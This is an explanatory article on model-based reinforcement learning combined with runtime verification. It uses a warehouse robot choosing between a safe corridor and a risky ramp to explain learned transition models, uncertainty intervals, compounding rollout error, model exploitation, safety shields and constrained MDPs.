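# Model-based reinforcement learning under unknown consequences, and its combination with runtime verification

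## Learning to act when outcomes are unknown, and checking an agent while it runs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for their results. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also builds a predictor of what its actions do and uses it to plan. Runtime verification, which comes from the formal study of software correctness, uses a second program to check a system's behaviour against a precisely written rule while the system runs. Combining the two is useful because a learning agent usually starts without knowing the consequences of its actions and can do damage while finding out. The predictor can provide a warning before the damage happens, and the checking program can act on it. Researchers have mostly built and tested these parts separately.

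### A robot with two routes

For example, a delivery robot might have to bring packages from a storeroom to a packing station. It can use a long corridor, which is known to be safe, or a short ramp, where it may slide into an area where people work. The probability of a slide is unknown.

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$ (here, the places where the robot can be), a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ that attaches a number to each such step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected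 return, where the return adds up the rewards and shrinks later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$J = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, gains 20 for a delivery, and loses 50 if it slides into the work area, which ends the trip. The corridor takes ten steps and the ramp three, and $\gamma = 1$. The corridor is then worth $20 - 10 = 10$ points. With slide probability $p$, the ramp's expected value is $-3 + 20(1-p) - 50p = 17 - 70p$. The ramp is therefore the better route only if $p$, which the robot does not know, is below 0.1.

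This situation is familiar in the field, though the numbers are invented. Delgrange (2026) describes a warehouse agent in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a vision paper that proposes a research agenda and presents no finished system. The agent trains in the main corridor and then identifies a rarely visited shortcut as a high-reward choice. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain none of the forklift traffic there.

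### Learning what pays, or learning what happens

A model-free agent learns which actions lead to high returns. Q-learning, a common model-free method, stores one estimate of the return for each pair of state and action, and adjusts it after each experience. With enough trips, the robot's estimate for the ramp settles near $17 - 70p$. That is enough to choose a route, but the estimate doesn't show which outcomes produced it. A score of 10 could belong to a slow, harmless route or to a fast one that ends among the workers one time in ten.

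A model-based agent learns what its actions do and uses this to work out which ones lead to reward. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics of the MDP, meaning that the agent can query any state and action repeatedly and in any order. Acting in the real world is irreversible because the agent must continue from the state its last action led to. With a model, the robot can simulate going down the ramp many times without injuring anyone.

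The simplest learned model is a table of counts. If $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$, the estimated probability is

$$\hat{T}(s,a,s') = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{x} n(s,a,x)}.$$

Two slides in forty crossings give an estimated slide probability of 0.05. The true probability may be different, and much of the rest depends on that difference, which is the model error.

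According to *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), model-based learning finds good policies quickly but becomes impractical as the number of states and actions grows. Model-free learning scales well but needs many samples, and the agent has to behave unsafely many times to learn which behaviour is unsafe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It estimates the transition probabilities only for the safety check, while the agent learns to act by plain Q-learning.

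### Three kinds of ignorance

"The agent does not know the consequences" can mean at least three things, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The robot may know every possible outcome and lack only the probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues formalise this as an "unknown MDP", in which the transition function gives the set of possible next states for each action without their probabilities. The ramp can lead only to the packing station or the work area, and more data will narrow down $p$. Their method assumes that the set of outcomes is complete, which they call much more realistic than assuming exact knowledge of the probabilities. This assumption seems fair for a mapped warehouse but demanding for a public street.

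An agent may also face outcomes it never imagined. For example, a sliding robot might knock over a rack of solvent that appears nowhere in its set of states. The table of counts has no row for this event, so the model does not even assign it a low probability. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study agents that start out aware of only some states and actions and have a special "explore" action that may reveal new actions. Whether such an agent can learn to act near-optimally depends on the chance of discovery. If the chance is too low, the agent never learns to do so. If it is somewhat higher, learning may take exponential time, and it takes polynomial time only above a further threshold. Halpern and colleagues regard unknown *states* as a minor matter, because an agent that lands in a new state can add it to the list and continue. That is reasonable when the aim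 is reward, but much less reassuring when the aim is safety, since landing in the new state may be the accident. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) avoids some of this problem by using an expert's advice to make the agent aware of missing factors, so that it does not have to stumble on them.

Finally, the robot may know $p$ exactly and still do harm, because nobody told it that the work area matters. Without the 50-point penalty, the ramp in the example is worth $17 - 20p$, which beats the corridor for any $p$ below 0.35. A robot that slides in among the workers on one trip in three is then behaving optimally. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, attribute such side effects to the incompleteness of any model, whether handwritten or learned. More crossings of the ramp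 will not help, so somebody has to write the harm into the reward or into a separate rule.

But labelling the harm does not solve the other two problems. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) notes that safe exploration remains a problem even if the objective correctly marks every unacceptable effect. A properly trained agent would avoid all those effects, but an agent can still take catastrophic actions while it is being trained.

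### Harm that can be learned only by causing it

In ordinary trial and error, an agent learns from its mistakes and can make up for them later. A chess program can lose ten thousand games while learning to play well, and the losses do no harm. Standard exploration methods assume that mistakes are recoverable in this way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that these methods choose actions at random or view untried ones optimistically, and make no attempt to avoid danger. R-max, an optimistic method, treats every action the agent has not tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward. A robot running R-max would be drawn to a ramp because it had little data on it.

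Random exploration is no safer. Suppose the robot has correctly learned to prefer the corridor but still picks its route by coin toss on one trip in ten. It will take the ramp on about 50 of its next 1,000 trips and, if the true slide probability is 0.2, slide on about ten of them.

With luck, the robot could establish that the ramp is safe from clean crossings alone, without ever sliding. To rule out a slide rate of one in ten or more at 95 percent confidence, it needs 29 crossings in a row without a slide. If the true rate is one in twenty, low enough to make the ramp the better route in the example, the chance of at least one slide during those 29 crossings is about 77 percent. The robot would probably hit the work area before it could show that the risk was acceptable.

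In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a choice between two untried actions, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent can find out only by taking one of the actions, and it can't undo that choice. They add that nearly all of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming, openly or tacitly, that the agent can recover from any error. Some definitions of success compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state, so an agent in Hell counts as doing perfectly well.

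Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove something stronger about agents with a very ambitious guarantee: that their performance will approach the optimum in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent can never stop testing things for good, because in some possible environment the best reward lies behind whatever it has stopped testing. Now suppose that an opportunity for self-destruction keeps coming back, each time with at least some fixed chance of success. Endless testing then brings the destruction about with probability 1. The only escape is that the opportunities dry up, which the three authors call being "incapacitated". (The proof also assumes that the environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever.)

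This theorem concerns the infinite long run and agents that rule out no computable environment in advance. It doesn't cover a warehouse robot with a floor plan, because the plan rules some environments out. A cleverer way of exploring would not have exempted the robot. Plaut and colleagues sort the known ways to avoid the problem by what they assume: that errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help. The corridor is prior knowledge. It gives the robot something safe to do before it has learned about the ramp, much like the option to abstain in the model from Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), where abstaining always earns 0 while committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount.

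### Checking the run

A penalty of 50 points discourages the slide but does not forbid it. If $p$ is 0.05, the ramp is worth 13.5 points against the corridor's 10, so a robot that has learned everything correctly will take the ramp, and it will slide on one trip in twenty. A designer who wants the robot never to enter the work area has to state that rule separately and have something enforce it.

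Runtime verification checks such rules. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. A program called a monitor does the checking. It reads the finite record of what has happened so far and returns a verdict. The work-area rule is a safety property, a formal statement that something bad never happens, and any violation of it shows after finitely many steps. The verdict is "inconclusive" until the robot crosses the line and "violated" from then on. It cannot be "satisfied" while the robot is still driving, because the next step might break the rule.

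Model checking, an automatic form of proof done before deployment, examines every possible execution of a model of the system. It therefore requires a model, and often runs into an enormous number of states. A monitor examines one execution and needs no model to do so, so it also works on systems whose internals can't be inspected. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues point out in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that a monitor's coverage is limited, since a clean run is no evidence about runs that did not take place. Testing is more like monitoring because it also examines individual executions, but testers choose the inputs beforehand, while a monitor checks the system on whatever inputs arise in use. Leucker and Schallhart accept the description "testing forever" for monitors that stay in the finished product.

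The case for runtime checking is stronger when the agent learns. A proof about its policy may no longer hold once learning changes that policy, and a proof about the ramp needs the value of $p$. Könighofer and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a learner in advance, because its behaviour is not yet known.

But a monitor, strictly speaking, only observes. It reports that the robot is in the work area once the robot is already there. Könighofer and colleagues note that even many enforcement methods step in only when the observed record is about to break the rule. This can be too late for a learning system, because a stop command does little once the wheels have lost their grip. To predict a violation, the checking program needs a model that connects the present state and the proposed action with what may follow. To prevent it, the program also needs authority over the robot's actions and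 safe actions to replace the unsafe ones. *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement*, a short research overview, also distinguishes monitoring, which identifies dangerous situations, from enforcement, which restricts what the system may do, preferably as little as possible. An enforcement program that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones is called a shield.

Könighofer and colleagues point out that if the agent knows nothing about how its environment behaves, no method can guarantee that even its first step is safe.

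### The loop

Together, the parts form a cycle that the robot repeats at every decision. Suppose it has crossed the ramp forty times and slid twice, and the rule allows at most a 1 percent chance of entering the work area on any trip.

1. **Observe.** The robot is at the junction and its policy proposes the ramp.
2. **Predict.** The learned model gives the probability of ending in the work area within the next three steps, the horizon of the check. From the counts this is 0.05.
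3. **Check.** The checking program compares 0.05 with the limit of 0.01 and rejects the ramp.
4. **Act or replace.** The robot takes the corridor instead. This works only because a permitted action exists; where every available action breaks some rule, an ethical dilemma, there is nothing to substitute.
5. **Update the model.** The robot records what happened, and the next prediction uses the new counts.

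Brorholt and colleagues have run a similar cycle in several test environments. Their agent acts, and the program counts the transitions, re-estimates the model and from time to time recomputes which actions to allow. Delgrange proposes a verifier that would also direct the agent's exploration towards regions where the model is unreliable.

Their experiments also have to deal with the last two steps affecting each other. An agent learns only about the actions it takes, and Brorholt and colleagues warn that an overly conservative check can, in extreme cases, prevent the agent from gathering the data that would relax it. After the replacement in step 4, only the corridor's counts grow. The ramp's record stays at two slides in forty crossings while the check rejects it, even if someone has covered the ramp with a non-slip mat.

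## How an agent learns a model of consequences, and how wrong the model can be

The warehouse robot's table of counts is the simplest learned model. Its estimates alone don't show how much data they are based on, since two slides in forty crossings and two hundred in four thousand both give 0.05. Researchers therefore put an interval around each estimate.

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. With $N$ trials and a permitted error rate $\gamma$, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

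$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}.$$

For forty crossings and $\gamma = 0.05$ this is 0.21, so at 95 percent confidence the slide probability is between 0 and 0.26. The Wilson score interval with continuity correction, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes, is usually tighter, as *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) points out. For the same crossings it gives 0.009 to 0.18. The ramp is better than the corridor only if the slide probability is below 0.1, and both intervals contain 0.1, so neither is narrow enough to show which route is better.

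An interval model is a Markov decision process with a lower and an upper bound in place of each unknown probability. A cautious planner assumes the least favourable probabilities that the bounds allow. With the Wilson interval, it values the ramp at about 4 points, so the robot takes the corridor, which is worth 10. Under the most favourable probabilities, the ramp is worth about 16. Some exploration methods plan using the most favourable probabilities, according to the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

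A guarantee for the whole model requires wider intervals than a guarantee for one transition, because every interval must contain its true probability. With a hundred unknown transitions and a total error rate of 5 percent, each interval may fail only 0.05 percent of the time, and the Hoeffding half-width for forty trials grows from 0.21 to 0.32. Treating each transition separately also wastes data. If three ramps have the same floor coating, a crossing of one is evidence about all three. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, write the transition probabilities as expressions over such shared parameters and obtain substantially tighter estimates than the usual interval methods.

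### Chance and ignorance

More crossings will narrow the interval, but they won change the probability of a slide. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would remove. If the true slide probability is 0.05, the outcome of a single crossing has variance $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, no matter how many crossings the robot has recorded. The standard error of the estimated probability after $N$ crossings is $\sqrt{0.0475/N}$, which is 0.034 after forty crossings and 0.0034 after four thousand.

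The distinction between ignorance and chance matters because ignorance is a reason to collect data or ask someone, while chance is a reason to take another route. A program that merges the two into one number cannot distinguish an action with a well-established risk from one that nobody has tried.

### When the states cannot be counted

Counting works only if the robot returns to the same states repeatedly. Exact speeds and camera images rarely repeat, so a model of them has to generalise from similar cases.

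A Gaussian process does this with an explicit measure of similarity. The inputs are past situations $x$ and the results $y$ that followed, for example the robot's speed at the top of the ramp and its sideways drift at the bottom. The designer picks a function $k(x,x')$, the kernel, that fixes how closely the results of two situations should resemble each other. For a new situation $x_*$, the output is a normal distribution with mean and variance

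$$\mu_* = k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad v_* = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*.$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values between all past situations, $k_*$ contains those between the new situation and the past ones, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each result. The model represents chance ($\sigma^2$) separately from ignorance ($v_*$). Suppose the robot has crossed once, at 0.5 metres per second, and the designer uses a standard bell-shaped kernel with a width of 0.2, a prior variance of 1 and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. At 0.5 metres per second, $v_*$ falls from 1 to 0.01. At 0.9 metres per second it is still 0.98, so the uncertainty at that speed is almost as high as before the crossing.

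However, the formula for $v_*$ does not contain $y$, so with a fixed kernel the variance depends on where the data lie and not on whether earlier predictions were correct. If the wheels lose their grip abruptly between two tested speeds, a smooth kernel will give a wrong prediction with low variance there. The time for exact computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, which limits the method to fairly small problems.

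Neural networks cope with far more data, but a single network has no counterpart to $v_*$. An ensemble supplies one. A designer trains several networks on the same experience from different random starting weights. Each member $k$ takes a state and an action and returns a mean $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$ for the next state. With $K$ members and an average mean of $\bar\mu$, the variance of the combined prediction is

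$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The first sum estimates chance. The second measures how much the members disagree, which estimates ignorance. Where data are plentiful, training makes the networks' predictions agree, but elsewhere they still differ because the networks started from different weights. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that the plain variance of an ensemble's predictions mixes chance with ignorance. It uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence instead, which compares the entropy of the pooled prediction with the average entropy of the members' predictions. The divergence is zero when all members predict the same distribution, even a wide one.

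The members of an ensemble can also all give the same wrong answer. If none of them receives the wetness of the floor as an input, they may all underestimate slides on a wet day. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) distinguishes this model inadequacy from chance and from ignorance of the parameters, and notes that the spread across members cannot estimate it.

DreamerV3, a system that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, tested on more than 150 tasks, learns from images or other sensor readings. It compresses each image into a short code and predicts the codes. One step works as follows:

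1. A recurrent network updates the model's memory from the previous memory, code and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. An encoder turns the new image $x_t$ and the memory into a code: $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$.
3. A transition predictor guesses the code from the memory alone, without the image: $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$.
4. Further networks, called heads, use the memory and the code to predict the reward and whether the episode continues or terminates. A decoder reconstructs the image, which keeps the codes informative.

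While the agent acts in the world, the encoder computes the codes from camera images. In a rollout, the transition predictor predicts the codes instead, so the model needs no new images. Hafner and colleagues show the model predicting 45 frames of video from five images and a list of actions. The policy learns entirely from rollouts of only 16 steps, and a separate network estimates the rewards after that.

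DreamerV3 represents uncertainty by assigning probabilities to many possible codes, so repeated rollouts lead to different futures. Hafner and colleagues also mix 1 percent of a uniform distribution into these probabilities to keep training stable, so no code ever has probability zero. But the architecture has no separate output for uncertainty caused by a lack of training data. A distribution concentrated on a few codes might come from training on many similar scenes or from a poor guess about a new one. To address this, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* trains an ensemble of next-code predictors on top of an already trained latent model.

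### From one step to twenty

To predict whether the robot will enter the work area, a program has to look several steps ahead. The model's first prediction becomes the input for its second, and the errors accumulate. The simulation lemma bounds the total error. The bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the true slide probability is 0.05 and the model's is 0.04, the distance is 0.01.

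If this distance is at most $\alpha$ in every state, the model's probability for any event within $n$ steps, such as entering the work area, is within $n\alpha$ of the true one. The proof compares a real and a simulated robot that start in the same state and follow the same policy. Their random draws can be paired so that, while they are together, each step separates them with probability at most $\alpha$. The probability that they separate within $n$ steps is then at most $n\alpha$, and the event can happen for one robot and not the other only if they separate.

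Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this reasoning to justify a shield that checks actions in DreamerV3 rollouts. They want to know the probability that a policy stays safe for $n$ steps. Their program runs $m$ rollouts in the learned model and takes the fraction that stay safe. This fraction can be wrong because the model is wrong or because $m$ is too small. Their earlier paper, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), covered only the sampling error and left learned models for future work. The later theorem states that the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

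$$\alpha \le \frac{\epsilon}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For a horizon of 20 steps, a total error of 0.05 and 99 percent confidence, the one-step error must be at most $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, and the program needs about 4,240 rollouts. The rollouts are the easier requirement to meet, because they run in simulation and their number does not depend on the horizon or the number of states.

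The limit of 0.0025 is twice as large as it should be. The proof compares the average distribution of states over the 20 steps, but a trip is unsafe if even one step is. If a model predicts no danger where the true danger is 0.0025 per step, the true probability of a violation within 20 steps is $1 - 0.9975^{20}$, or about 0.049. The model error alone then takes up nearly all of the allowed 0.05, although the proof assigns only half of that to model error. Keeping the other half for sampling error requires a one-step error of at most 0.00125.

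*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) gives a version for continuous states that does lead to this stricter value. It requires the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, to be at most $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$, which is about 0.000003 in the example. DreamerV3's training reduces a related divergence, between the encoder's codes and the transition predictor's guesses, but Hafner and colleagues switch that part of the loss off once it falls below 1. The two quantities are not identical, since part of DreamerV3's loss reflects real chance in the images, but the training does nothing to bring the model near the theorem's condition.

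Errors in position can grow faster than errors in probability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the error after $H$ steps at order $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$, where $\epsilon$ is the one-step error and $L$ is the factor by which the dynamics can stretch a small difference in one step. With $L = 1.2$, the error after 20 steps can be about 190 times the one-step error. If differences shrink from step to step, the total error stays bounded. Robots that touch things are a hard case because contact can make the dynamics jump, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls long rollouts "intrinsically brittle" where that happens.

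### Eighteen billion visits

How much experience would bring the one-step error down to 0.0025? For a model built from counts, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the error in a given state is at most $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the agent has tried every action that its policy is at all likely to choose there at least

$$m \ge \frac{|S|^2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||S|}{\delta}$$

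times, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and 99 percent confidence this comes to about 18 billion visits for each pair of state and action. A robot that crossed the ramp once a minute would need 34,000 years.

Eighteen billion visits are enough whatever the true probabilities are, but a model with fewer visits may also be accurate. The figure is this large mainly because the proof requires an error below $\alpha/100$ for each of the 100 possible next states separately. Goodall and Belardinelli note that in a grid world with only four possible next states, 4 can replace $|S|$, which lowers the requirement to about 21 million. The Weissman bound, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* lists alongside Hoeffding's inequality, limits the error over all next states at once and requires about 6 million visits for the original 100 states. For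 the ramp alone, with two outcomes and a slide probability near 0.05, roughly 50,000 crossings would be enough.

All of these figures still scale with $1/\alpha^2$, so halving the permitted error quadruples the data needed. Doubling the horizon halves the permitted error, so it also quadruples the data. Even 50,000 crossings would involve about 2,500 slides.

The theorem also requires the model's error to be small in *every* state, which its two authors call a strong assumption. They suggest that a small error in the states relevant to safety may be enough. In their Atari experiments, they allowed an error of 0.09 over 30 steps and used 512 rollouts. For those settings, their formula gives only about 75 percent confidence, even if the model meets the error condition. They could only hope that DreamerV3 met it.

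### What an average hides

Developers usually measure a model's average error on data held back from training. That average can be low even when the model is wrong about a rare danger. Suppose the robot spends one step in 200 on the ramp, the only dangerous place in the building. Its model is perfect everywhere else but gives slides a probability of zero instead of 0.05. The average one-step error is then $0.05/200 = 0.00025$, a tenth of the 0.0025 limit.

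Training has the same weakness, because it also minimises an average. Rare events may also be missing from the data. With a slide probability of 0.05, about one robot in eight would see no slide in its first forty crossings. With a probability of 0.01, about two in three would see none. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly notes that good calibration overall, meaning that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, does not guarantee good calibration in rare, safety-critical cases.

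Average accuracy may also be a poor guide to performance. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) compared predictors in a hundred obstacle scenes and found no detectable difference in success rate, although the predictors' position errors differed widely. But when the experimenters supplied wrong values for the vehicle's mass and thrust, one model's success rate fell by more than half.

### A policy that finds the model's mistakes

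Model errors do more harm when the agent searches for the plan with the highest predicted return than when it picks plans at random, because the search favors plans whose return the model overestimates. Suppose ten routes are all worth 10 points, and the model's prediction for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest prediction will be nearly 18 on average. With a thousand routes, it will be about 26. The chosen route is still worth 10, so a more thorough search only increases the overestimate. This is usually called model exploitation, and Delgrange's shortcut without forklifts is an example.

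A policy can train for a long time without any sign of the problem, because its score inside the model keeps rising. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a policy for a ten-hero battle game that learned in long rollouts inside a world model. When trained only in the model, the policy won no real games, and the paper notes that "exploitation is invisible from inside the dream". The remedy was to retrain the model on the policy's newest real games, which corrects the model in the situations the policy now reaches. This is reasonable for a video game, but the warehouse robot would have to act on its model's mistake before the new data could correct it.

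A safety check that relies on the same model inherits its mistakes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that an optimistic model can predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions and so delay a needed intervention.

By contrast, *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences were probably small because the agent predicted only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. This is a single task, and comparing average returns gives little information about rare accidents.

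Model errors compound over a rollout, so methods usually keep rollouts short, but a check then cannot detect dangers beyond that short horizon. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) tries to make long rollouts usable. It trains 100 networks, having found the usual five inadequate at long horizons, and adds layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network and reduces compounding errors.

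### How well the models estimate their own errors

Another defence is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the members of an ensemble disagree. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty and on whether disagreement grows with the model's error. Singh, an independent researcher, tested this on a published five-member ensemble model of a four-legged walking robot.

Disagreement ranked the errors well. Over rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. But disagreement greatly underestimated the size of the errors. If the estimates were calibrated, about 68 percent of errors would lie within one predicted standard deviation. The actual share was 16 percent at one step and 4.6 percent at 100 steps. The predicted deviation would have to be multiplied by 6.6 at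 one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps, so no constant factor can correct it.

Singh traces the shortfall to several causes. The five members share 89 percent of their parameters. The program also feeds them all the same averaged prediction after every step, which keeps their rollouts from diverging. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. The members' individual estimates of randomness were even worse, because the expected training loss is $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$, which is lowest when the predicted spread $\sigma$ is zero.

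With a separate correction for each horizon, about 68 percent of errors fell within one standard deviation, as they should, but large errors were still too common. At 100 steps, 84 percent of errors fell within two corrected standard deviations, rather than the expected 95 percent. Errors beyond two standard deviations were therefore about three times as common as the corrected model predicted, and these are the errors that a safety check most needs to account for.

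Singh also trained new models to see how error grows with the horizon. Some learned only from one-step targets, and others from their own rollouts. At 368 steps, the one-step models had 5.9 times the error of the others and did worse than predicting the average state. At a single step they were slightly better, at least on short stretches of data, so a one-step test would have favoured the models that were worse at 368 steps. These results come from one robot with one gait, and Singh did not train a policy, so how the miscalibration would affect actual use is still unknown.

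*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) reports better results, with low calibration error on test videos. It trained video models of robot manipulation with proper scoring rules, which are losses that are lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The test videos came from the same dataset as the training videos, so the result applies only to the behaviour that produced that dataset.

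A change of policy can undo such calibration even if the model and the world stay the same. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, showed this with a published model and 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm. They used conformal calibration, which measures the model's errors on known data and draws a region around each new prediction wide enough to cover a chosen share of those errors, here 90 percent. When the mix of actions stayed the same, the regions contained the true outcome 90.2 percent of the time. When they calibrated on a mix that favoured small arm movements and tested on one that favoured large movements, where the model makes larger errors, coverage fell to 55.0 percent at the strongest shift.

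Giving more weight to the calibration errors from large movements brought coverage back to 90.9 percent, but reduced the effective sample size from 500 to about 73. The experiment covers single steps and reweights recorded data, so no new policy controlled the arm. The correction also requires that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy takes in the same situation. If the robot has never taken the ramp, there are no errors to reweight, and the missing information has to come from crossing the ramp or from someone who already knows it.

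## Exploring before the dangerous actions are known

Measuring the ramp's danger by crossing it takes many crossings, and the robot may slide during them. Suppose the rule allows a slide probability of at most 1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the ramp complies, the robot needs 299 crossings in a row without a slide, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. If the true probability is 1 percent, the robot will slide about three times on average in 299 crossings. Even a ramp with a slide probability of 0.1 percent would fail this test about one time in four. To pass it 95 percent of the time, the ramp would need a slide probability of about 1 in 5,800.

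The crossings made during the test are as dangerous as any later ones, so an agent that has to be safe from its first step needs some knowledge that it didn't get by trying. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, call safe learning of their kind "impossible without further assumptions". For the warehouse robot, the prior knowledge could take several forms:

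- a known safe starting region, such as the corridor;
- a backup policy, such as a braking routine that works from any position near the top of the ramp;
- smooth dynamics, meaning that a slightly higher speed leads to only slightly more drift;
- a trusted supervisor who can answer questions or take over;
- labelled hazards, such as a map with the work area marked on it.

### Limits on average cost

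A labelled hazard is enough to write down a constraint. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $C$ and a threshold $d$ to the ordinary kind. The agent looks for the highest expected return among the policies that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d,$$

as *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) puts it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the popularity of this form by its mathematical convenience. The cost adds up over time just as the reward does, so an algorithm can subtract it from the reward with a weight $\lambda$ and then solve an ordinary problem.

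The constraint applies to an average, so it permits individual disasters if they are rare enough. Let a slide have cost 1, set $d = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 1$, and let the true slide probability be 0.05. The ramp is then worth 13.5 points and the corridor 10. The best policy that meets the constraint takes the ramp on one trip in five, chosen at random. It slides on $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$ of its trips and earns 10.7 points on average. Each ramp trip carries five times the risk the designer probably had in mind.

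An average also trades severity against frequency. If scraping a wall has a cost of 1 and hitting a worker has a cost of 100, a route that scrapes the wall on every trip has the same average cost as a route that hits someone on one trip in a hundred. A chance constraint limits the probability of any violation during a trip. If both events count as violations, it favors the route with the collisions, because 99 percent of trips on that route have no violation.

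A third option is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is still an average loss, but only over the worst few percent of cases. In the worst 5 percent of trips, the average loss is 1 on the scraping route and 20 on the collision route, so a limit of 10 rules out only the collision route. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes how CVaR is used in healthcare, where treatment policies have to limit rare but severe adverse events.

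The strictest constraints must hold with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires this even during training, and names planetary exploration and healthcare as applications. This requirement works for a speed limit, which the robot can always obey, but it permanently rules out the ramp if there is any chance of a slide.

Designers can sometimes replace one constraint with another. Wachi and colleagues give an inequality that links expected cost to a chance constraint:

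$$\Pr[\text{some step is unsafe}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.01 therefore also keeps the probability of an accident below 0.01. But this constraint can be far too strict. If a robot that slides needs ten steps to leave the work area, each slide counts as ten unsafe steps, so the slide probability has to be below 0.001. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two formulations are not equivalent. With discounting, the guarantee no longer holds, because an accident at step 200 counts for only 0.13 when $\gamma = 0.99$. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) sets $\gamma = 1$ for its chance constraints because future threats in engineering are often as important as present ones.

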